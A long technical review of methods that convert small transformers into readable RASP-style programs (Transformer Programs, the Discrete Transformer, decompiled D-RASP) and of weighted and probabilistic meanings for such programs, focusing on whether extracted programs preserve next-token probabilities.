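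The researchers attribute the poor accuracy more to the search for a program than to the language it is written in. Reversing a sequence takes only two layers with one attention head each, and a correct program exists for every length. Starting from random values, a network of this size learned programs with only about 24% accuracy on sequences of up to 16 tokens. When the researchers set the attention tables and all the gates by hand and trained the rest, accuracy rose to 99.9% in two runs and 80.8% in a third. When they set everything except one attention table, training did not find the correct program.

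Training is therefore another possible cause of a poor forecast. Gradient descent may be unable to find a program for the right distribution, even if one exists and is short enough to read.

### What extraction does to a good network

*What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) examines the method on nine algorithmic tasks, with 2,160 models trained for the initial comparison. It scores three versions separately: the soft network used in training, the network with discrete choices, and the extracted Python code.

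The soft network and the program extracted from it can differ greatly in accuracy. In one addition experiment, the soft network answered 90.50% of problems completely correctly after 71 of 500 passes through the data, but the program extracted at that point got all the answer digits right on only 14.16%. Unlike the network's score, the program's score ignores unused output positions, which should make a high score easier to achieve.

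On the paper's default schedule, the temperature at that point would still have been about 1.3. Components were still reading blends of variables, and later components could have come to depend on those blends. Extraction replaced each blend with a single variable. Gradual cooling gives later components time to adapt, but it didn't preserve the accuracy either, and the network's score had fallen to 56.12% by the end of the 500 passes.

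Discretisation lowers accuracy in some runs but not others. On the double histogram task, which is to count how many distinct values are as frequent as the current one, all five runs reached soft accuracies above 99.89% after the researchers adjusted the training data. After discretisation, their accuracies were 32%, 77%, 92%, 97% and 100%.

The same problem would affect probabilities. A soft network could be well calibrated and lose its calibration at extraction, because its classifier was trained on different inputs. Friedman and colleagues keep the classifier from the original training. A simple remedy would be to refit it to the discrete variables after extraction, which is ordinary logistic regression and much easier than searching for a program. Without regularisation, refitting guarantees that the average forecast for each label matches the label's frequency in the training data, both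 overall and for each value of each categorical variable.

### Correct counts and wrong answers

The original experiments on RASP tasks measured token accuracy, the share of individual outputs that are right. Lee and colleagues also report sequence accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if every scored token is right. For frequency ranking, where the program lists the values in a sequence from most to least common, the best initial program had 82.89% token accuracy and 16.45% sequence accuracy. For addition, the figures were 75.12% and 2.73%.

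Neither measure tests probabilities, since both depend only on the highest-scoring label. Log loss would not have the same gap between tokens and sequences in a language model that predicts one token at a time, because the log loss of a text is the average loss per token times the number of tokens.

A program can get every sequence in a test sample right and still contain errors. One program for the histogram task, which is to count how often each value appears in the input, answered every test sequence correctly. But given seven copies of 4, it returned 6 at every position. Its numerical head had correctly counted seven copies, but the classifier had no label for seven because no training example had that answer.

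A softmax would not have fixed this program, since a missing label has no score, which amounts to a probability of 0.

Lee and colleagues traced an error in frequency ranking to the scores. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. One head had correctly counted four 4s. At the second output position, the correct answer, 3, scored 15.894 without that count's direct contribution, and the wrong answer, 4, scored 15.797. The count lowered the score of 3 by 8.584, to 7.310, but lowered the score of 4 by only 1.445, to 14.353.

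The researchers later trained a larger model on more data with more ties between values. It returned 4, 1, 1 for the same input, so the second position was still wrong. They give the scores of all the labels for both programs, which makes it possible to work out the probabilities that a softmax would have produced there:

| Answer at the second position | First program: score | First program: softmax | Later program: score | Later program: softmax |
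|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.887 | 0.030 | 13.771 | 0.499 |
| 3 (correct) | 7.310 | 0.0008 | 9.036 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 14.353 | 0.969 | 13.766 | 0.496 |

The first program would have given a wrong answer 97% probability. The later program split its probability almost evenly between two wrong answers, whose scores differ by less than 0.005. The extracted code returns only the top label, so both errors look equally definite. The probabilities would at least show a user that the later program's prediction was uncertain, though both programs gave the correct answer a probability below 0.5%.

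These explanations cover particular errors. Lee and colleagues did not recover the full algorithm of either program, each of which has more than 2,000 lines of code and 96 attention heads and MLPs.

### Adaptive Transformer Programs

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) loosens the method in three places. First, as the temperature falls, training gradually replaces softmax with sparsemax, which makes the choices discrete sooner because it can give alternatives a weight of exactly 0. In the earlier example, softmax at a temperature of 0.1 gave `tokens` 0.81 and `positions` 0.19, while sparsemax would give them 1 and 0.

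The other two changes add graded values. Numerical heads can add up real numbers that depend on position, as well as whole-number counts. Categorical heads can combine the original matching rule with attention based on real-valued scores:

A = g × A(matching) + (1 − g) × A(scores),

where g is a learned gate between 0 and 1. If the two patterns select different positions and g is 0.7, the head gives those positions weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which a single binary selector can't do. Keeping such a blend in the final program would have a cost. The head's output would no longer be a single category, so a later MLP could not simply look it up in a table.

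Lai-Dang and colleagues call this "uncertainty-aware" attention because g depends on how far the matching pattern is from a learned reference pattern. That distance measures disagreement between attention patterns, not how likely the program's answer is to be right.

Their programs were shorter on all the tasks they report. For question classification, the length fell from 5,520 lines to 827, where a line is an active rule or operation in the extracted program, and accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6%. For named entity recognition, F1 was 75.1, compared with 75.8 for the original method.

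The largest gain in accuracy, on double histogram, may owe a lot to a weak baseline run. Lai-Dang and colleagues report 91.81%, up from 66.78% for the original method, but Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.40% for the original method on the same kind of task. When Lee and colleagues tested their own implementation of the changes on frequency ranking, average token accuracy was 65.0%, compared with 81.8% without the changes. Differences in implementation could explain part of that drop.

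All these tasks involve predicting labels, and the reported measures are accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and program length. The changes make the program's internal computation more graded, but the experiments do not test whether its output probabilities improve.

### The Discrete Transformer

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) go further and make every variable a real number. In their Discrete Transformer, an attention head copies a single number from one position, and a small MLP usually combines two numbers into a new one. After training, they test whether each head follows a simple rule, such as always reading the previous position. They then replace each MLP with a formula found by symbolic regression, which searches for a short expression that fits a set of inputs and outputs.

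For example, one network learned to say whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. Its extracted code simplifies to

y = x(t) + x(t−1) − 2 x(t) x(t−1),

which is exactly right for zeros and ones. The extracted programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. They also worked on tasks with real-valued answers, such as an exponential moving average, where the error was below one millionth.

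The output is a single graded number, not a distribution. Zhang and colleagues describe some of their tasks as language modelling with next-token prediction, but they train the network on squared error, and for whole-number tasks they round its output before measuring accuracy. If the next bit is 1 with probability 0.7, the output with the lowest expected squared error is 0.7, so for bits the unrounded output could serve as a probability. Rounding would change 0.7 to 1. With three tokens numbered 0, 1 and 2, even the unrounded output can equal a token that never occurs, because the best output is 1 when 0 and 2 are equally likely and 1 has probability zero.

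A program could avoid this by computing a separate number for each token, but the benchmark tasks do not need this because each has one right answer. The attention is also poorly suited to computing the frequency statistics that simple language models use. A head that copies one number cannot average over a whole prefix, and Zhang and colleagues say that such computations may need more layers as sequences get longer. For a task that asks for the average of all numbers so far, they kept soft attention and treated averaging as an additional operation. When the inputs are zeros and ones, this is the same computation as `frac_prevs`.

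### Discreteness makes programs checkable

The best defence of discrete programs is that people can check them on every input in a limited range, rather than only a sample. Lee and colleagues did this for the histogram task, using all 335,922 sequences of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. One network trained on the original data failed on 42 of them, each containing a value that appeared six or seven times. The classifier had no label for 7, but this explains only six of the failures. The other 36 required the answer 6, which did have a label.

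The researchers then added more examples with large counts and retrained the whole model five times. All five discrete networks answered all 335,922 inputs correctly. The exhaustive check had revealed the original failures despite a perfect score on a sample, and the failing inputs showed the researchers which examples to add to the training data.

The same approach worked less well for sorting, where only one network from about 30 exploratory retraining runs passed a check of 19,530 inputs. Lee and colleagues also used an automatic solver, which either proves that no input in a given range breaks a rule or finds one that does. For double histogram, the solver took about 100 minutes on sequences of seven tokens, including the beginning-of-sequence token, and did not finish within eight hours on sequences of eight. They then ran the program on all 279,936 sequences of that length. Jiang and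 colleagues connect C-RASP programs to Lustre, a language for programs that process streams of data, so that they can verify them with existing tools.

Checking a program in this way requires its internal variables to be discrete, but not its output. The solver that Lee and colleagues use already handles the classifier's real-valued weights, and it could also check claims about relative probabilities. For example, "b" is at least twice as likely as "a" exactly when its score is higher by at least ln 2, which is a linear comparison. For a small range of inputs with known probabilities, one could run the program on every input and compute the KL divergence for each.

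Programs are much harder to check on ordinary text, because nobody has a table of the correct next-token probabilities and there are too many possible inputs to try them all. Some guarantees require neither the table nor exhaustive testing. If all the variables are categorical, each can favour one label over another by at most the largest difference between their weights. The sum of these differences over all the variables, plus the logarithm of the number of labels, is an upper limit on the log loss for any input and any label the classifier has. With twenty variables that each contribute at most 1 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit is about 31 nats. This is far too loose to show that the program is a good language model, but it rules out an infinite loss.

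## Decompiled RASP: programs with softmax attention and logits

Researchers restricted the Transformer Programs and Discrete Transformer networks in advance so that they could convert them into code. Huang and colleagues instead take small transformers trained in the ordinary way and translate them into D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). This language keeps RASP's selectors, aggregation and elementwise operations, but its selectors hold real-valued scores, its aggregation uses softmax, and its programs output next-token logits.

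### The operations

A D-RASP variable holds a vector of real numbers at each position. Every program starts with two such variables, `token` and `pos`, which store the token and its position as one-hot vectors.

`select` takes a query variable q, a key variable k and a matrix A. The score with which position i reads from position s is

α(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s).

A simpler version replaces q(i)ᵀ A with a fixed row vector, so the score depends only on the key.

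`aggregate` adds up any number of selectors, applies softmax to the sum, and averages a variable w with the resulting weights:

v(i) = Σ exp(α₁(i, s) + … + αₚ(i, s)) w(s) / Σ exp(α₁(i, s) + … + αₚ(i, s)),

where both sums run over the positions s up to and including i. Elementwise operations can apply any function to the vectors at a position. Finally, `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to get one number for every token in the vocabulary, and the program adds up these projections:

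prediction(i) = softmax(A₁v₁(i) + … + Aₘvₘ(i)).

For some tasks, a sigmoid replaces the softmax and gives each token its own number between 0 and 1.

With these operations, a head that scores three positions 0, 1 and 2 needs only one selector, and a component that raises the logit of "Mary" is one `project` line. The bigram model also becomes shorter, because one aggregation can average whole one-hot vectors:

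```
prev = aggregate(select(k=pos, q=pos, op=(k==q-1)), token)
succ = aggregate(select(k=prev, q=token, op=A), token)
logits = project(element_wise_op(succ, func=ln), op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

Here `k==q-1` stands for a matrix that gives the preceding position a very high score, and `inp==out` for the identity matrix. Suppose A gives each matching position ten times the weight of any non-matching one, and the text is "a b a c a b a" after a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. At the last position, the three matches hold "b", "c" and "b", and the other four letters are all "a". With BOS left out of the vocabulary, the program gives "a" 4/34, "b" 20/34 and "c" 10/34, or about 0.12, 0.59 and 0.29. The RASP program gave 0, 2/3 and 1/3. Soft attention smooths the forecast by mixing in some of the overall letter frequencies, but a letter that has not yet appeared still gets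 a probability of 0.

### Translating a transformer exactly

The translation starts from the residual stream at the input, which is E `token` + P `pos`, where E and P are the embedding matrices for tokens and positions. If Q and K are a head's query and key matrices, its attention score is

(E token(i) + P pos(i))ᵀ Qᵀ K (E token(s) + P pos(s)).

Multiplying this out gives four terms, one for each combination of token and position, and each becomes a `select` line. The matrix for the token-token term is Eᵀ Qᵀ K E. Its rows and columns correspond to tokens, so a person can read off which tokens attend to which, whereas the dimensions of the residual stream usually have no obvious meaning.

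Two `aggregate` lines then compute the averaged tokens and positions that the head outputs, and an elementwise operation reproduces the MLP. The same procedure works for each later layer. The program ends with a `project` line for every variable, and the projections sum to the transformer's original logits.

Layer normalisation interferes with this procedure because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the whole residual vector. The contributions of separate variables then no longer simply add up. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the division:

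γ (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β becomes γ′ (x − mean) + β.

Theorem 3.2 states that if a GPT-2-style transformer exactly satisfies the linear layer norm assumption, one can use its weights to write a D-RASP program with the same input-output map. The program then has the same logits and next-token probabilities as the transformer, so the KL divergence between their output distributions is zero.

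The GPT-2 models from which Baroni and colleagues removed layer normalisation use constants in exactly this way. By the theorem, each model therefore has a D-RASP program that assigns every next token the same probability as the model does. These models are old and slightly overconfident, but they are real language models, so a RASP dialect can express next-token distributions.

### Why the program grows so fast

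The exact program can be enormous. Each head makes an averaged copy of every existing variable, so a layer with H heads multiplies the number of variables by H + 1, and its MLP adds one more. The number of selectors grows even faster, because each head needs one for every pair of a query variable and a key variable. For a model with the 12 layers and 12 heads of GPT-2 small, the line-count formula gives more than 10²⁶ lines, almost all of them selectors in the last layer.

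Huang and colleagues report that one four-layer, four-head model translates into a program of 16,201,616 lines. Their count assumes that each MLP has been split into a separate operation for each input, an approximation made later in their method. This splitting makes the number of variables grow tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20,000. The same formula gives 331,700 lines for the exact translation, which leaves the MLPs unsplit.

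Size grows only modestly in the other direction, from program to transformer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues note that a C-RASP program with n variables fits in a transformer of width 2n plus a constant.

D-RASP's definition also allows a much shorter exact translation. A variable can have any dimension, and an elementwise operation can be any function, including layer normalisation, so one could store the whole residual stream as a single variable and use two lines per head. GPT-2 small would then take a little over 300 lines, with its layer normalisation intact. But the program would be as hard to read as the original weights, because its variables would have 768 unlabelled dimensions.

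Readable variables thus require the exponential growth and the linear layer norm assumption. The short version also shows that the number of lines is a poor measure of complexity unless each line is simple. Even a selector with readable rows and columns would have 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

### Pruning and primitives

To get a short program, Huang and colleagues remove connections that the model can do without. They replace a removed component's output with a learned constant, and train a gate for each connection to minimise

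average KL(original ‖ pruned) + λ × expected number of remaining connections.

A larger λ gives a shorter program that may imitate the model less well. Without ever writing out the full translation, the method first prunes connections between whole components, then separates the remaining connections into paths and prunes those, and finally prunes individual query-key terms. During the first stage, it also learns the constants that replace the standard deviations in layer normalisation.

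Different values of λ produce a range of programs for the same model, and readers can browse many of them in the interactive viewer from *Decompiling Transformers* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues). Decompilation counts as successful if at least one program matches the original model on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a match if the program and the model give the same top token at every position that counted in training. The researchers then select the shortest program that meets this threshold.

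They next try to replace its learned parts with primitives, which are simple functions and matrices from a library. For example, an MLP might become a function that returns its input unchanged or one that puts all the weight on the largest entry, and a matrix might become the identity. They multiply all matrix primitives by 10,000 so that the softmax puts nearly all its weight on the highest-scoring entries. They keep a replacement if match accuracy stays high enough, and push the entries of the remaining matrices towards zeros and whole numbers.

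For the four-layer model above, which finds the most frequent letter in a string, the result is a three-line program. Apart from its treatment of special tokens, it reads:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty selector list makes attention uniform, so `a1` holds each letter's share of the sequence so far. The letter with the largest share gets the highest logit. A one-layer model trained on the same task yields essentially the same program.

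Primitives replaced only 34% of the selectors, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP operations in the published programs. To understand the rest, a reader has to inspect heatmaps of matrices or examples of an MLP's inputs and outputs.

### A rounded fragment that matches C-RASP

Under the conditions of Theorem 2.1, D-RASP programs define exactly the same functions as C-RASP, the dialect that counts positions and compares the counts. The D-RASP programs must not use `pos`, and their matrices may contain only −∞ and logarithms of positive rational numbers. The theorem also assumes that the results of aggregations and elementwise operations are rounded down to a fixed precision.

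The logarithms turn attention weights into ratios of whole numbers. If "a" has a score of ln 3 and "b" a score of 0, each "a" weighs three times as much as each "b", and the share of "a" in the average is

3 × #a / (3 × #a + #b),

where #a and #b are the counts. This share is at least 1/2 exactly when 3 × #a is at least #b, which C-RASP can test directly. Since a rounded average has only finitely many possible values, a finite set of such tests can determine which one it takes.

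D-RASP can test whether there are at least as many a's as b's by averaging 1 for each "a" and −1 for each "b". With one more "b" than "a" in 1,001 letters, the average is about −0.001. Rounding down to the hundredth gives −0.01, so a negative average stays negative at any length. Rounding to the nearest hundredth would give 0, and the test would wrongly succeed.

"The same functions" means the same predicted token at every position, or the same set of allowed tokens for models with a sigmoid output. The theorem does not compare probabilities, though the rounded fragment can still output useful ones. For the two coins described earlier, D-RASP can use uniform averages that include BOS to make the ten comparisons that select a nearly exact forecast, then project the logarithms of the forecast's probabilities into the logits. But the theorem would treat this program as equivalent to any other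 that ranks the same letter first at every position.

### Which models could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected to find short programs mainly in models that length-generalise, meaning they stay accurate on inputs longer than those in training.

| | Length-generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not length-generalise | Of these, decompiled |
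|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

These figures use the model that generalised best on each task. The three algorithmic failures were parity, addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. In the five languages where a model generalised but the method failed, replacing layer normalisation with a linear map changed too many predictions.

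Repeating the training with ten random seeds gave a less consistent pattern. On a task that interleaves three majority problems, the method decompiled two models even though none of the ten length-generalised. On copying strings in which every pair of neighbouring symbols is unique, all ten generalised, but it decompiled only seven. The replacement by primitives lowered the match accuracy of two published programs to 80% and 86%, so they no longer meet the 90% criterion.

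Some of the extracted programs use operations that are awkward in Tracr. To copy a string with unique pairs, a model has to find an earlier position where both the current and preceding symbols match. At one point in training, the model did this by adding two selectors, so that a position matching both got the highest score. A single softmax head can perform this "and" operation. Later in training, with accuracy still high, the model's MLP instead combined three symbols into one variable with more than 4,000 dimensions.

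### Sorting with diffuse attention

The sorting program has five lines:

```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token, op=A)
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The input lists the numbers between a start marker (BOS) and a separator (SEP). The model then writes them in ascending order, followed by an end marker (EOS). Given "10 15 4 9", it should output "4 9 10 15" and then EOS.

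The matrix A gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one or, at SEP, to the smallest number in the list. The elementwise operation then turns the average into a definite choice.

Suppose, with invented scores, that when the current number is 9, the number 10 scores 9, the number 15 scores 5, and everything else scores 0. When the current number is 15, everything scores 0 because nothing larger is available. Adding up the attention weights for each symbol gives:

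| Current number | BOS | 4 | 9 | 10 | 15 | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 15 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In the first row, the elementwise operation selects 10. In the second, no number dominates the average. The trained operation maps diffuse averages like this one to EOS, so diffuse attention serves as the stop signal.

Where RASP would use a default value, this model learned to get the same information from the shape of a softmax average. Only one next token is correct and the program outputs it, so the spread of the weights does not represent uncertainty about the next token. The extracted program matches the model on 90% of inputs and also gives the correct answer on 90%.

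### Brackets up to depth four

The program for balanced brackets nested at most four deep is shorter still. Here "a" opens a bracket and "b" closes one:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line computes the shares of BOS, "a" and "b". As with the two coins, dividing by the share of BOS recovers the difference between the counts, which here is the depth:

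depth = (share of "a" − share of "b") / share of BOS.

The elementwise operation allows "a" if the depth is below four, "b" if it is above zero, and EOS if it is zero. For example:

| Prefix after BOS | Shares of BOS, a, b | Depth | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | a, EOS |
| a a b | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1 | a, b |
| a a a a | 1/5, 4/5, 0 | 4 | b |

The program agrees with the original model on 99% of inputs. The models for maximum depths of two and twelve use more complicated versions of this algorithm, in which attention gives "a" and "b" unequal weights. So trained heads sometimes use weights that a single binary selector cannot produce, even for a task that uniform attention can solve.

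After "a a b", the sigmoid gives both "a" and "b" a value above one half. Each value indicates separately whether its symbol is allowed, as in the symbol-prediction task, so the values need not sum to one. Huang and colleagues chose this output because it was simpler than language modelling, since formal languages have no inherent probability distribution over strings.

A small change would let the program output a distribution. Suppose a random source opens another bracket with probability 0.3 and closes one with probability 0.7 at depths one to three. The program could keep its first line, have the elementwise operation return ln 0.3 for opening and ln 0.7 for closing at those depths, and end in a softmax. D-RASP can express this program, but the experiments do not show whether training would produce it or pruning would preserve it.

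### When a program matches but its probabilities are wrong

The pruning objective includes KL divergence, so pruning takes probabilities into account. But the final test is match accuracy, and the paper and its appendices give no KL value for any extracted program.

This matters less for the algorithmic tasks. Those models end in a softmax, but their training loss covers only the part of the sequence where the input determines the answer. If the model and the program both give the right token nearly all the probability, their distributions are nearly identical.

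The two-coin example shows how badly the test can fail when the next token is uncertain. Suppose a transformer has learned the exact forecast, and only the prediction at the end of each string counts. If every string has an odd length, the two letters cannot be tied, so the exact forecast always gives the more frequent letter the higher probability. The three-line program for the most frequent letter then agrees with the transformer's top prediction on every input, which gives it a match accuracy of 100%.

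Its probabilities are far too extreme. In a long string from the a-heavy coin, the shares of "a" and "b" are about 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying them by 10,000 gives logits of 8,000 and 2,000, so the log loss is about 6,000 nats when "b" comes next, which happens 20% of the time. The average loss is about 1,200 nats, compared with 0.50 for the exact forecast. The acceptance tests for primitives would not prevent this, because they too check only the top predictions.

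D-RASP could express a correct program that differs from this one only in its later lines. It would compute the same shares, recover the difference between the counts as the bracket program recovers depth, and project the logarithms of the exact probabilities.

Pruning can introduce smaller errors. In the earlier example with two rules for "Mary", removing the suppressing rule leaves "Mary" as the most likely token and produces a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats. If all inputs were like this one and the rule depended on a single connection, any λ above 0.08 would favour removing it. Choosing the shortest program that passes the 90% threshold favours large values of λ, so it tends to discard components that only adjust probabilities.

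The test for layer normalisation has a similar weakness. Entropy neurons adjust the model's confidence through the last normalisation before the output. Replacing that normalisation's varying scale with a constant could greatly change the model's confidence on individual inputs but have little effect on match accuracy. Training the constant to minimise KL divergence limits the average error, but a single constant cannot reproduce adjustments that differ between inputs.

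A nearly perfect program can also have a match accuracy of 0%. Suppose every letter in the coin strings counts, including the first, where both letters should have a probability of 0.5. If the transformer gives "a" a probability of 0.5001 and the program gives it 0.4999, their most likely letters differ at the start of every string. Match accuracy is then 0%, although the KL divergence at that position is less than one ten-millionth of a nat. Ordinary text has many positions where several words are almost equally likely, so requiring agreement at every position would cause the same problem.

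### Prospects for language models

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple RASP program could express a whole language model, because the training data vary too much and include both grammar and world knowledge. They suggest that language models might contain short sub-programs for particular tasks. They cite induction heads as evidence, which occur in large models and work like the program they extracted for copying strings without repeated symbols.

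They have not yet tested this idea. Their method also assumes the learned position embeddings of GPT-2, while most newer language models represent position differently. In a June 2026 blog post about the method, Aleksandra Bakalova, one of the paper's two lead authors, describes success with "small models and simple tasks" and mentions no extension to random data. No later paper seems to have decompiled a model trained on such data, though a recent one could be easy to miss.

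A next experiment that would take little compute is to train a small transformer on the two coins or on randomly generated brackets, where the exact probabilities are known. Researchers could then report the KL divergence from both the transformer and the true source after each stage of pruning and simplification. A sub-program in a real language model would be harder to assess. Like the heads that lower the logit of "Mary", it may shift probability between words without changing which word is most likely, so it would affect the log loss but often not match accuracy.

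## Weighted and probabilistic meanings for transformer programs

The theorem that equates a fragment of D-RASP with C-RASP compares predicted tokens, so two programs can count as equivalent even if they assign very different probabilities. A theory of programs as language models has to define which distribution a program represents. It can do this in at least three ways: the program can compute a distribution deterministically, its operations can carry weights, or it can draw random samples while it runs.

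### One source, three programs

Suppose someone secretly picks one of two machines, each with probability 1/2. Both machines start by writing "a". After each "a", machine 1 writes another with probability 1/2 and machine 2 with probability 3/4. Otherwise the machine stops. The probability that the string is "aaa" and comes from machine 1 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16. For machine 2 it is 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 9/128. The total probability of "aaa" is 17/128, or about 0.133.

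A deterministic program can return the next-token distribution directly. Every "a" after the first multiplies the odds in favour of machine 2 by 1.5, so in RASP's causal mode the program is:

```
n = selector_width(select(tokens, "a", ==))
r = 1.5 ** (n - 1)
p_a = (0.5 + 0.75 * r) / (1 + r)
p_end = 1 - p_a
```

| Letters so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of another "a" | 0.625 | 0.650 | 0.673 | 0.709 | 0.744 | 0.7499 |

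The in-context bigram program is of this type, and so are the programs that Huang and colleagues extract, which end in logits.

A weighted program instead describes the possible histories of a string and attaches a weight to each step:

```
m1 = 1/2 * (1/2 for each "a" after the first) * 1/2
m2 = 1/2 * (3/4 for each "a" after the first) * 1/4
weight = m1 + m2
```

The result depends on what "+" and "*" mean. With ordinary arithmetic, the program returns the probability of "aaa", 17/128. If every positive weight becomes "true", "*" becomes "and" and "+" becomes "or", the program returns "true", because a machine can produce this string. If "+" returns the larger of its two arguments, the result is 9/128, the probability of the most likely single history. One program thus has several meanings, but each gives a value to a complete string, so getting a next-token distribution takes further work.

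The third kind of program makes the hidden choice itself:

```
machine = sample(1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/2)
p_a = 1/2 if machine == 1 else 3/4
```

This program generates strings with the right probabilities if it draws `machine` once per string. If it drew again at every position, its probability of continuing would always be the average, 0.625, and "aaa" would have probability 0.146 instead of 0.133. A definition of the programming language would therefore have to state how long a program keeps a randomly drawn value.

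Scoring a text that someone else wrote is also harder for a sampling program. After ten a's, a single run forecasts either 0.5 or 0.75, while the correct forecast is 0.744. Averaging many fresh runs gives 0.625, which is still wrong because the draws do not depend on the text. The program would have to weight each run by the probability its machine assigns to the letters so far.

### Classifiers and autoregressors

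In *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, Yang and colleagues present a theory that covers the first two kinds of program. Its weights come from a semiring, a set with an addition, a multiplication and an identity element for each. Multiplication distributes over addition, as in ordinary arithmetic, but subtraction and division need not be possible. The paper uses two semirings, the Boolean one (true and false, with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication) and the nonnegative real numbers, extended by infinity. A weighted language is a function that gives every string a weight. With Boolean weights, it is an ordinary formal language, since each string is either in the language or not.

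The theory splits a model into two parts. A state encoder reads a string and produces a state after each symbol, which may depend only on the symbols so far. An output function then converts states into weights. This separation lets the same encoder serve two purposes. A classifier applies its output function only to the last state and returns one weight for the complete string. An autoregressor applies its output function to every state and returns a weight for each possible next symbol, including an end marker. The weight of a string is then a product:

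P(w) = P(w₁ | start) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(end | w).

Together with the two semirings, this makes four kinds of model:

| | Boolean weights | Real weights |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | accepts or rejects a string | gives a string a score |
| Autoregressor | gives the set of allowed next symbols | gives a next-token distribution |

Most theorems about transformers and RASP dialects concern the top left cell, and language models belong in the bottom right one.

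Yang and colleagues require an autoregressor to be normalised, meaning that after any prefix, the weights of all possible completions add up to one. This is a stronger condition than having the next-symbol probabilities add up to one at every step. Suppose a model writes only a's and, after writing n of them, stops with probability 1/(n + 2)², so its first few stopping probabilities are 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. Each step has a proper distribution, but the model has a 50% chance of never stopping, so the probabilities of all finite strings add up to only 1/2.

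If the encoder has finitely many states, a model with a softmax output stops with probability 1. Softmax gives the end marker a positive probability in every state, and the smallest of these finitely many probabilities is some ε > 0. The probability that the model is still generating after n symbols is therefore at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

### Why neither kind of real-weighted model contains the other

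Yang and colleagues compare the two kinds using encoders built from formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL). Each formula, such as "there has been no b since the last a", is true or false at a given position, depending on that position and earlier ones. An encoder with m formulas has at most 2^m states.

A classifier with such an encoder can therefore give strings at most 2^m different weights. The paper's counterexample is (½a)*, in which each "a" multiplies the weight by 1/2. The strings "a", "aa" and "aaa" have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and longer strings continue the pattern, so the language has infinitely many weights and no LTL classifier can compute it. An autoregressor can produce infinitely many weights from a single state because it multiplies one number per position.

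As printed, the example's expression gives the empty string weight 1, so the weights add up to 2 and the language violates the paper's own normalisation condition. The autoregressor that gives "a" and the end marker probability 1/2 each computes (½a)*½, which halves every weight and makes the total 1. The argument against classifiers is the same for the corrected version.

In the opposite direction, the language (1a)* gives weight 1 to every string of a's. A classifier can easily compute it by returning 1 for each of these strings. No autoregressor can, because the probabilities it gives to strings sum to at most 1, while these weights sum to infinity. An autoregressor that always continued with probability 1 would also fail, because it would never finish a string.

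A theorem about the scores that a RASP dialect can give to complete strings does not establish which language models the dialect can express, because classifiers are limited by reading a single state and autoregressors by having to define probabilities.

### What prediction at every step adds

With Boolean weights, normalisation is not a problem, and comparing classifiers with autoregressors shows more clearly what an autoregressor gains by giving an output at every position. Yang and colleagues find that for transformers with hard attention that reads the rightmost best match, it gains nothing, because classifiers and autoregressors define the same languages. These transformers cannot recognise the set of strings with an even number of a's, so they also cannot generate exactly that set.

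There is a gain for softmax transformers that have no position embeddings and round every number to a fixed precision, including the numbers inside attention. Earlier work matched these transformers, as classifiers, to a weaker logic whose formulas can test whether a condition has held at some point so far, but cannot refer to the previous position. According to Yang and colleagues, repeating a symbol never changes whether such a formula accepts a string. No classifier of this kind can therefore recognise the language (ab)*, which contains "ab", "abab" and so on, but not "aab".

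An autoregressor needs only the current symbol to define the same language. At the start and after "b", it allows "a" or the end marker. After "a", it allows only "b". The string "aab" fails because only "b" can follow the first "a". The product over positions checks each symbol against the prediction made just before it, so no single state has to compare neighbouring symbols.

This supplies exactly one step of looking back, which isn't enough for (aab)*. After an "a", the autoregressor would have to allow another "a" if it is the first of its pair and "b" if it is the second, but the current symbol is the same in both cases. To prove that no cleverer formula helps, Yang and colleagues rewrite each string as a sequence of neighbouring pairs:

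- "aab" becomes (start, a), (a, a), (a, b), (b, end).
- "aaab" becomes (start, a), (a, a), (a, a), (a, b), (b, end).

A formula that can look back one step in the original string becomes a formula about single pairs, with no looking back. The pair sequences for "aab" and "aaab" differ only in a repeated pair, so the formula must accept both strings or reject both. But only "aab" belongs to the language.

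If attention keeps exact numbers and only the other parts round, the corresponding logic includes counting, as C-RASP does, and autoregressors again have an advantage. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment with strings made of alternating blocks of a's and b's. Transformers with k layers can recognise strings of k blocks but not k + 1, while on the symbol-prediction task they can handle k + 2 blocks but not k + 3. So a depth limit proved for recognition can underestimate what transformers can do in prediction.

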